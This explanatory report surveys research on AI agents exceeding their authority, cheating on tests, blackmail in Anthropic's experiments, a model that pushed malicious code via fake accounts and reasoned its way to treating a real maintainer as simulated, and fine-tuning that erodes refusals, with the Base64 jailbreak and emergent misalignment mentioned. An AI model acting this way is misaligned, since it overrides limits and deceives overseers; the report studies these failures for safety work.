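| Model | Runs exceeding authority, low effort | Runs exceeding authority, high effort |
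|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% |
| All four | 19.3% | 19.1% |

More reasoning made almost no difference on average, but two models changed in opposite directions. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed within its authority more often and Claude Sonnet 5 less often, and both differences were statistically significant. Results also varied by framework, with GPT-5.6 Sol exceeding its authority in about 14% of runs in two of the frameworks and 18.9% in the third. Each framework adds its own system prompt and tools, and the study did not separate their effects.

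Zhang and colleagues compared attacks with ordinary difficulties using 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in the source of pressure. One task in each pair contained a malicious injection, such as a forged approval or a planted command. The other contained an ordinary difficulty: a vague request, an urgent-looking item next to the one the user had asked about, or an approved procedure that took more steps than a shortcut. Agents exceeded their authority in 17.6% of runs with an injection and 23.5% of runs with an ordinary difficulty. All four models did so more often with ordinary difficulties, though for GLM 5.3 the difference could have been chance.

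A model's resistance to attack is a poor guide to how it behaves when nobody attacks it. This is probably because developers train models to recognise injections, while an awkward procedure looks like part of the task. The study didn't test this explanation.

Potential harm did not reliably deter the agents either. In 91 other pairs, the unauthorised action caused direct harm in one version, such as lost data or leaked personal details, and none in the other. Agents took the action 17.9% of the time when it caused harm and 20.8% of the time when it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

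Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This correlation may not be causal, since agents may ask more often in tasks where the limit is easier to notice, and Zhang and colleagues say that any causal claim would first require studies with real users. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas a busy person handling many requests might approve some. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both exceeded its authority and asked the user something, it asked its first question only after its first unauthorised action.

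### Why 19.2% is not an everyday rate

Zhang and colleagues' design doesn't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised. All 286 tasks derive from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, and each contains a pressure known or designed to produce the same result. Most everyday requests contain no such pressure. The team also left the unauthorised action technically possible to observe what agents would do without access controls. A company that restricts its agents' permissions would block some of those actions. And 118 of the tasks contain a malicious injection, so the overall figure mixes attacks with ordinary use. The 23.5% from the paired tasks is more relevant to agents under ordinary pressure, but it has the same selection problem.

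Other features of the benchmark lower the figure. The judge looked only for the actions listed in each contract and ignored any other overreach. Runs lasted about five minutes and at most 35 turns, so failures that develop over hours or days could not appear. The everyday rate is probably much lower than 19.2%, given how the team chose the tasks, but we can't tell from the study how much lower.

The comparisons between conditions are more dependable than the headline figure, because the same selection applies to the conditions being compared. The team also ran 30 tasks three times in each of the 24 configurations. Agents completed the task within their authority in 75.7% of single runs, but in all three runs in only 63.6% of cases. One run in which an agent does this is therefore weak evidence that it will do so in the next.

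### What an explicit prohibition adds

AuthorizationBench mostly measures whether agents respect unstated limits. It deliberately leaves out any text that would reveal which action is off limits. An operator can write the limit down, and this helps.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 frontier models on 23 hacking exercises. Each exercise hides a secret string called a flag, which the model is supposed to find by breaking into a practice system. Many models instead searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from the test software's files. When no instruction forbade this, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, and all but one of the models cheated.

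Kouremetis then added an instruction to solve the exercise legitimately and not to search for the answer online. A third version listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even under the strictest prompt, eight models still passed exercises by cheating, and four models cheated more with a prohibition than without one. Models also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test software. With only 23 exercises per model in each condition, the results for individual models are uncertain, and the four increases may be partly due to chance.

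Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments showed the same pattern with more serious conduct. Models acting as email agents in fictional companies sometimes resorted to blackmail, and explicit prohibitions in the prompt reduced harmful acts but did not eliminate them. Anthropic later removed the behaviour with further training.

### How far current models differ

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says an agent is cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or breaks an explicit rule. Cheating is the one way of exceeding instructions for which the newest models have scores that can be compared. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios.

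*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the scenarios, in which an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. The agent deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using, then finishes without reporting the deletion. As with PocketOS, the agent completes its task by destroying something that belongs to a different part of the work.

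| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan tested 20 models, and the seven that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

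The best scores are encouraging for behavioural control because these models could have cheated and almost never did. Differences in training are the most likely reason. A model's developer predicts its score less reliably than the top of the table suggests, since three Google models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging how closely the scenarios resemble their own work.

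Gemini 3.8 Flash scored worst of the 20 models Gray Swan tested, but in AuthorizationBench it exceeded its authority in about 20% of runs, which was close to the average and less often than GLM 5.3. The two tests define misconduct differently and use different tasks, which was enough to move the same model from near the average to last. An operator choosing a model for a clinic's database would learn more from a trial on a copy of that database than from either ranking.

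## Does behaviour taught by fine-tuning carry over to new situations?

Training is the most likely reason the best agents almost never cheat in Gray Swan's scenarios, but a company that uses those agents needs them to behave the same way in its own work. Trained behaviour sometimes carries over to very different situations. Anthropic found that teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas made it behave better when it faced a dilemma itself. But in July 2026 a newer Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a test, and in a replay it kept attacking even when its own answers described the attack as harmful. Developers can't yet predict whether trained behaviour will carry over to a new situation.

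### What the training objective constrains

In reinforcement learning, the developer wants answers with a high score r(x, y). Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model, because a model trained on the score alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Write P₀ for the original model's probabilities and P for the new model's. For an input x, training tries to maximise the average, over the answers y that the new model produces, of

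r(x, y) − β × log( P(y | x) / P₀(y | x) )

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two are identical. The number β sets the weight of the penalty.

The problem has an exact solution:

P*(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. We can check the solution by rearranging it to give r(x, y) and substituting that into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of P from P*. Only the divergence depends on P, so the best choice is P = P*, which makes the divergence zero.

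The new probability of an answer is therefore proportional to the old probability times exp(r/β), so no finite gap in score can bring it to zero. The invented clinic agent made a forbidden delete call three times in ten. If every answer without the call scores 10 points more than every answer with it, training at β = 1 divides the odds of deletion by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which takes them from 3 to 7 down to about 1 to 51,000. A service that handled 200,000 such requests a day would still make about four forbidden calls daily. At β = 2, the same gap divides the odds by only 148, and the agent deletes about once in 350 requests.

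Real training only approximates this solution. It stops after a limited number of steps, and the model learns only from answers it generates. As a bad answer becomes rarer, there are fewer chances to score it and lower its probability further.

The formula also applies to one input at a time, and a developer can score answers only to inputs in the training set. Because the same weights process every input, training has some effect on the model's answers to requests unlike any in that set, but the objective doesn't determine what that effect will be. It depends on generalisation, the way a change learned from some inputs alters the model's output on others.

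### Abilities that outrun safety training

Safety training can fail to carry over to kinds of input it did not cover, a problem that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called mismatched generalisation in *Jailbroken*. Pre-training covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model can be capable on inputs that its safety training never reached. Their best-known example used Base64, a code that computers use to send files as plain characters. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64 in pre-training, and it answered harmful requests written in Base64 that it would have refused in ordinary English.

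Encoding requests is an old trick, and a developer can counter it by adding encoded requests to the safety training. But the same mismatch can return whenever models gain an ability that safety training did not cover, as they did with tool use.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the blackmail in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments largely to a gap in safety training. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the safety data consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for chatbots, but not for an agent that could read a company's email and act on it. Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on what pre-training had taught it to expect of an AI, much of which probably came from science fiction. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI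 a name other than Claude, though the rate was still high under its own name.

### Near-copies of the test, and advice to other people

Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and compared the resulting models on three tests set in fictional scenarios. In each test, the model could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before fine-tuning, it did so in 22% of runs on average.

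They first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios like the tests, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined to act unethically. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%.

The team then kept the same kind of scenario but changed how the AI declined. While generating the transcripts, they gave the model an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about its role and act openly within established rules, and they deleted it before training. The AI still declined, but it was more likely to explain its decision in terms of its values. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

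In the last set, called "difficult advice", the user has the dilemma. They could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and they ask the model what to do. The model has no tools and only gives advice.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
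| Near-copies, AI declines and explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people with a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to match the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the team skipped this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of runs, hardly better than a model with no extra training.

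Training on the advice and training on the larger set of near-copies worked equally well on these tests. In a separate automated audit for a wider range of misconduct, the near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score of the experimental models. Similarly, among Anthropic's released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

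The likely explanation is that near-copies share the test's structure as well as its moral content. A model can improve its score by learning to decline whenever a scenario pairs a strong goal with an obvious temptation. All the test's scenarios have this structure, so a better score could reflect either that habit or a broader change. The audit's scenarios vary more. A conversation about someone else's copyright dispute doesn't resemble an opportunity for blackmail, so a model that improves on the blackmail test after training on such conversations has probably learned something about the reasons for declining. Kutasov and colleagues interpret their results in roughly this way, but say they don't fully understand why their methods work. They also warn that training on near-copies spoils the test. The developer then loses a way to detect the problem, much of which remains.

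Training on other material that looked nothing like the tests also helped. The team took a base model, one that had only been pre-trained, and trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably, none of them specifically about blackmail. After some general chat training, the model resorted to blackmail in 19% of runs, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents and stories. In a related experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety chats, where the model had no use for them, brought a small further improvement.

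Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the blackmail test and its two companion tests. Kutasov and colleagues note that this result comes from their current tests and doesn't guarantee safety in all situations.

### Mixed results elsewhere

OpenAI had less success with training on documents. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model on documents about badly behaved AI. The model behaved worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect mostly disappeared after further training in reasoning. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents had described good or bad AI.

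The two companies used different models, documents and later training, and nobody has worked out which difference mattered. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that other developers might get different results, so a developer who uses the method has to measure its effect again.

A study of narrower problems was more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents on Claude Opus 4.8 that searched for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each trial trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight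 experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, found less effective methods.

All ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the agents had clear targets to correct. Two tests of deception also have more in common than giving advice and resisting blackmail do. The study shows that fine-tuning can teach a model more than how to pass a particular test, at least for failures researchers can already measure.

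The most sceptical assessment comes from Lindsey (2026) at Anthropic, who wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies the internals of Claude models and presumably sees more training results than the company publishes. The assessment is a general judgement and doesn't include a failure rate.

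Fine-tuning could generalise poorly in most attempts and still produce a few methods that work well. That would be consistent with the success Kutasov and colleagues reported in May, because they describe trying many variants of their data, and their headline results come from the variants that worked best.

### The July incident and its replay

In July 2026, the UK's AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts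 to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI had not specifically told the model to avoid manipulating people. Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying that, for models with alignment training, "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary". In other words, AISI had assumed that the training would carry over to a hacking exercise. The exercise was an unusually hard test of that assumption, because AISI had set it up incorrectly and it had no apparent solution.

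In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code. They summarised the run up to that point, then added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.

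They gave the model each edited summary and let it continue the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet so that its actions could not affect anyone. Separately, they gave it the same summaries and asked about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But in the task itself, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits.

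Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). The explicit prohibition reduced attacks, which the information about harm had not done, but the rate was still far too high. The prohibition was part of a summary, and it might have worked better in a system prompt or a user's message, where operators usually state such limits.

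Safety training had evidently shaped how Mythos 5 answered direct questions about harm, but it had much less influence on what the model did in the middle of a long and frustrating task. AISI suspects the training generalised differently to the two situations, but says it lacks the details of the training process needed to confirm this. In Anthropic's experiments, training on advice had improved conduct in agent tasks. Mythos 5 came after Anthropic adopted those methods, but its actions in this task still didn't match its answers.

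Mythos 5's written reasoning suggests that this happened because the model often concluded, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers counted 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

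AISI calls this "motivated reasoning". It would also weaken many written rules. For example, a system prompt that forbids attacks on real people leaves the model to decide who is real, and a model that reasons this way could break the rule while appearing to follow it.

Other models behaved inconsistently too. Six of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues compared in the replay, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they had answered that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. All the experiments used hacking exercises, so they don't show how often models behave this way in office or clinical work.

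Anthropic itself called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In a separate investigation of similar incidents, it identified two recurring problems: biased reasoning about whether the model was on the real internet, and a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, but those observations had not shown how serious the problems could become.

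### Why newer models did better

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the July run was a fluke. In each one, the model could try to attack someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
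| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did far better, with rates of 1% or less. Better training or a growing ability to recognise tests could explain this, and both may well have contributed. The written reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but did so much more often in the newer Anthropic models' runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, and that AISI says its data can't settle the question.

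OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. The figure for Astra is hard to interpret, because the tool results in these simulations were fabricated and its reasoning included a statement to that effect in 89% of runs. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, so the trend may already have reversed, although those tests measure something different.

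The two scores of 0% probably have different causes. Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning for not attacking mostly concerned harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as steps it expected to fail. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models like GPT-5.5 could attack more often where attacking is easier. An operator who saw only the scores would have no reason to prefer either model.

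### What developers can and cannot predict

Fine-tuning can teach a model to do more than repeat its training examples. Developers have become better at choosing training data, partly because they now check the results on tests that differ from that data.

Researchers still learn what works mainly by trying it, and Kutasov and colleagues call several of their results surprising. Lindsey lists one thing Anthropic needs from interpretability research as the ability to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

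Unlike a model's developer, a company that buys access to the model usually can't see the training data, so it can't judge how closely its own use resembles that data. If the clinic's supplier reports that a model reliably refuses to destroy medical records when asked in conversation, the clinic has learned little about what the same model will do forty steps into cleaning up a database. Even a trial on a copy of the database covers only the version of the model the clinic tested, because later fine-tuning can weaken what earlier training taught.

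## Why can later fine-tuning undo earlier safeguards?

A model's safeguards and its other abilities depend on the same weights, so training that improves one can unintentionally damage the other. The risk falls mainly on companies that adapt a model someone else made safe. Suppose a software supplier downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on appointment notes and sells the result to a clinic. The original developer's safety tests did not cover the fine-tuned version. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* that the developer who did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage.

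### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) were the first to show the effect on a leading commercial model. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on public datasets of ordinary requests and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 grade each reply for harm from 1 to 5.

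| Model | Training data | Replies with the worst grade, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Even after fine-tuning, most replies did not get the worst grade, and deliberately harmful training data did far more damage. But nobody in these runs was trying to weaken the models, and the Llama runs used the officially recommended settings. More aggressive settings, which a hurried developer might choose, generally weakened the safeguards further. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected, so a spot check on other topics could have missed much of the change.

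Both models are now old, but Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Extra safety training had first reduced the models' compliance with harmful requests to 0%. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples from the Alpaca dataset then raised it to between 59.6% and 85.7%. These are mid-sized models from 2024, and it's an open question whether the largest current models lose their safeguards as easily.

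In nearly all this research, "safety" means refusing harmful requests from users. The clinic also cares about rules such as "never delete records", and it can't tell from a refusal rate whether fine-tuning has weakened those.

### The first words of a reply

One explanation is that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers. The two versions assigned very different probabilities to the first few tokens and much more similar ones after that.

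The researchers also showed that the first few words of a reply can strongly affect whether a model refuses. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful instructions. When they started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. In pre-training, a model learns that text beginning with an apology usually continues as a refusal. Safety training can therefore greatly reduce harmful answers by making such an opening likely, while changing little else in the model's behavior.

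The probability of an answer is a product, so we can split a harmful answer into its first token and everything after it:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety training cuts the first factor from 0.9 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.8. The product falls from 0.72 to 0.0008. If later fine-tuning on friendly, helpful answers raises the first factor to 0.3, the product rises to 0.24, even though the new data contained nothing harmful.

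The usual training methods make this shortcut likely. Examples written for supervised fine-tuning don't include refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal produces almost no harmful openings to score.

Newer safety training can affect tokens further into a response. Compared with a standard method, a staged method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on that study's scale. This made the models more robust when an attacker supplied the opening words, but it does not establish whether the safeguards survive later fine-tuning.

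### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the safeguards in the weights of the Llama 2 chat models. They estimated how much each weight mattered for refusals and for general tasks, and found that about 3% mattered mainly for refusals. Disabling those weights raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0 to over 90%, with little effect on general ability.

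Damaging a few weights is enough to break a model's refusals, but Wei and colleagues found that freezing those weights during fine-tuning preserved the safeguards only against minor changes to the model. They suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the frozen weights. Seth and colleagues note that other researchers dispute whether safety and ability can be separated in this way at all.

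### Training that curves into the safeguards

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that training for an unrelated task can bend towards the few directions in a model's weights that matter for safety, even if it starts out missing them. Without this bending, such training should miss those directions almost entirely, because a model has billions of weights.

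Write θ* for the weights at the start, θ(t) for the weights after training time t, and g for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start. Training moves the weights against the gradient, but the gradient changes as they move. Early in training,

θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t × g + (t²/2) × (∇g)g

The first term is motion in a straight line, and the second is the bend in the path, where ∇g describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Even if the straight-line motion is at right angles to the safety-relevant directions, and so does no damage, the bend may point partly into them. If the component of (∇g)g in those directions has size at least γ, the weights drift into them by at least about γt²/2.

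The damage grows with the square of the drift. Let λ be the smallest curvature in the safety-relevant directions, a measure of how sharply the model's behaviour changes when its weights move that way. The loss of safety is then at least about

½ × λ × (γt²/2)² = λγ²t⁴ / 8

Springer and colleagues state the result without the constant, as a loss that grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴, where t is training time. Doubling t multiplies this lower bound by 16, so the damage could go unnoticed at first and then look like a sudden collapse.

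The paper calls the degradation "structurally inevitable", but its theorem holds only early in training and only if γ is greater than zero. Its experiments supported the claim that safety depends on a few sharply curved directions. Measuring the bend itself took too much computing power, so the experiments used a simpler score of how far the final change from fine-tuning overlaps with the safety-relevant directions. The score separated most of the damaging datasets from the safe ones when training could change all the weights. It did not work well for LoRA, a popular method that uses less computing power by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged.

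In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary examples and tracked how far its weights moved in a "danger direction", the direction in which they move when the model trains on harmful data. The weights moved quickly at first, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and the score dropped below 1.

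The late collapse resembles the one Springer and colleagues predict, but the drift doesn't match their formula, in which drift starts slowly and speeds up. The two teams measured different directions, so the mismatch doesn't refute the formula. The results suggest a threshold past which a little more drift does a great deal of damage.

### Refusals that no longer reach the output

According to the routing study by Guo and colleagues, the fine-tuned model still detects that a request is harmful, but the last steps of its computation no longer turn that detection into a refusal.

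The team estimated, layer by layer, how strongly a model's internal state favoured refusing or complying. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended higher. Copying the last layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. A high figure is to be expected here, because almost no computation follows the last layer.

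The ease of repair is better evidence. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, 10 safety examples were enough to bring compliance with harmful requests back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples, it took 50 safety examples. A model that could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones would presumably need more.

The proposed explanations agree that refusals depend on something small, but disagree about why ordinary training disturbs it. Earlier researchers had blamed a minority of training examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 examples with the least conflict. In one version of Llama 3.1, compliance with harmful requests still rose from 0% to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for random examples. Fine-tuning therefore weakened refusals even when there was little conflict, although more conflict made the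 damage worse.

In Springer and colleagues' geometric account, a safety-trained model is fragile from the start because its safeguards lie in sharply curved directions. Guo and colleagues, however, found that safety training lowered the curvature roughly a hundredfold in most layers, and that fine-tuning then raised it again near the output, by a factor of 11.2 in the final layer. The two teams used different models and different safety examples, so we can't tell which account holds more generally. Under either, the clinic's supplier can't make fine-tuning safe just by checking the training data for harmful content.

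### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on data that is bad in one narrow way can change its behavior on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, in work later published as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that had a security flaw the assistant didn't mention. They then asked it selected open-ended questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

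This differs from the loss of refusals, because the fine-tuned model still refused most harmful requests. The effect also did not occur when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. It apparently depended on what the code implied about an assistant that would provide it without a warning.

Springer and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, "persona shifts", in which training on bad conduct strengthens internal features that correspond to a certain kind of character, and these features affect the model's behavior on every topic. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) puts more weight on the loss of existing alignment, arguing that narrow training erodes the internal structures that define it. Both explanations could be true.

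Springer and colleagues add a geometric explanation. In their experiments, training on bad medical advice or risky financial advice made models about as harmful as training on openly harmful data, and the overlap scores were similar. They class both datasets as "seemingly benign", although the advice is wrong. A supplier that trains a model on poorly checked medical answers may therefore make it behave worse outside medicine as well.

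Emergent misalignment is the reverse of Anthropic's finding that training a model to give good advice about ethical dilemmas improved its own conduct in very different situations.

### The language of the training data

The effect of fine-tuning on harmless data also varies with language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues translated 1,000 harmless question-and-answer pairs from English into eight other languages (*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, 2026). They fine-tuned six small models on each of the nine versions. Counting repeats and variations, they compared 357 models on 440 unsafe prompts, in English and in the language of the training data.

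The largest highlighted increase was in Google's Gemma 3 4B, which complied with four times as many unsafe requests in Portuguese after training in Portuguese. Training in English had almost no effect on its compliance with unsafe requests in English, and training in other languages generally reduced it. A developer who tested only in English could have concluded that the model had become safer.

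Among the smallest models, training in Hindi raised Gemma 3 1B's compliance with English prompts from 30.2% to 76.8% but lowered Qwen3 0.6B's from 83.2% to 36.5%. Qwen3 0.6B's drop may reflect general damage, since it also complied with fewer harmless requests after fine-tuning. Across the six models, changes in general ability did not reliably predict changes in safety.

The main experiments used strong training settings on models with at most 4 billion weights, so a larger model might change less. Training in Hindi with a milder setting still raised Gemma 3 1B's compliance to 44.8%. Automatic graders produce figures like these, and *Lost in Refusal* (2026) examines how reliably they judge models after multilingual fine-tuning.

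### Repairs during and after fine-tuning

A developer can mix safety examples into the new training data. When Qi and colleagues did this while fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca in 2023, the share of replies with the worst grade fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 safety examples and to 22.1% with 1,000. It was 5.5% before fine-tuning. In the routing study, ten examples fully restored refusals, but they came after the ordinary training, and the models had already had extra safety training on explicit refusals. The results may differ because of the order of training, the models or the data.

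Another method protects the opening of the reply. Qi and colleagues (2024) changed the training objective to strongly discourage departures from the original model's probabilities for the first five tokens, and only weakly for later ones. They tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful replies to 1.5% of harmful instructions before fine-tuning.

| Task | Harmful replies, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful replies, protected opening | Task score, ordinary | Task score, protected opening |
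|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The protection worked well, but it reduced performance slightly on two of the tasks and more on mathematics. A second model, Gemma 1.1 7B, never exceeded 2.9% with ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks, so there was little to repair. How easily fine-tuning undoes safeguards evidently depends on the model as well as the data.

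Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat the problem as forgetting and borrow methods from continual learning, the study of how models learn new tasks without losing old ones. The method that did best keeps a store of harmful prompts x, each with the scores z that the safe model gave to possible next tokens. During fine-tuning, the model f trains on the new task and on the stored prompts together, to minimise

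loss on the new task + c × average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

The second term grows as the model's scores move away from the stored ones, and c sets its weight. In tests on three tasks and three model families, this method preserved safety better than the alternatives and kept the models useful for the new task. The continual-learning methods also helped when the new data contained some harmful examples.

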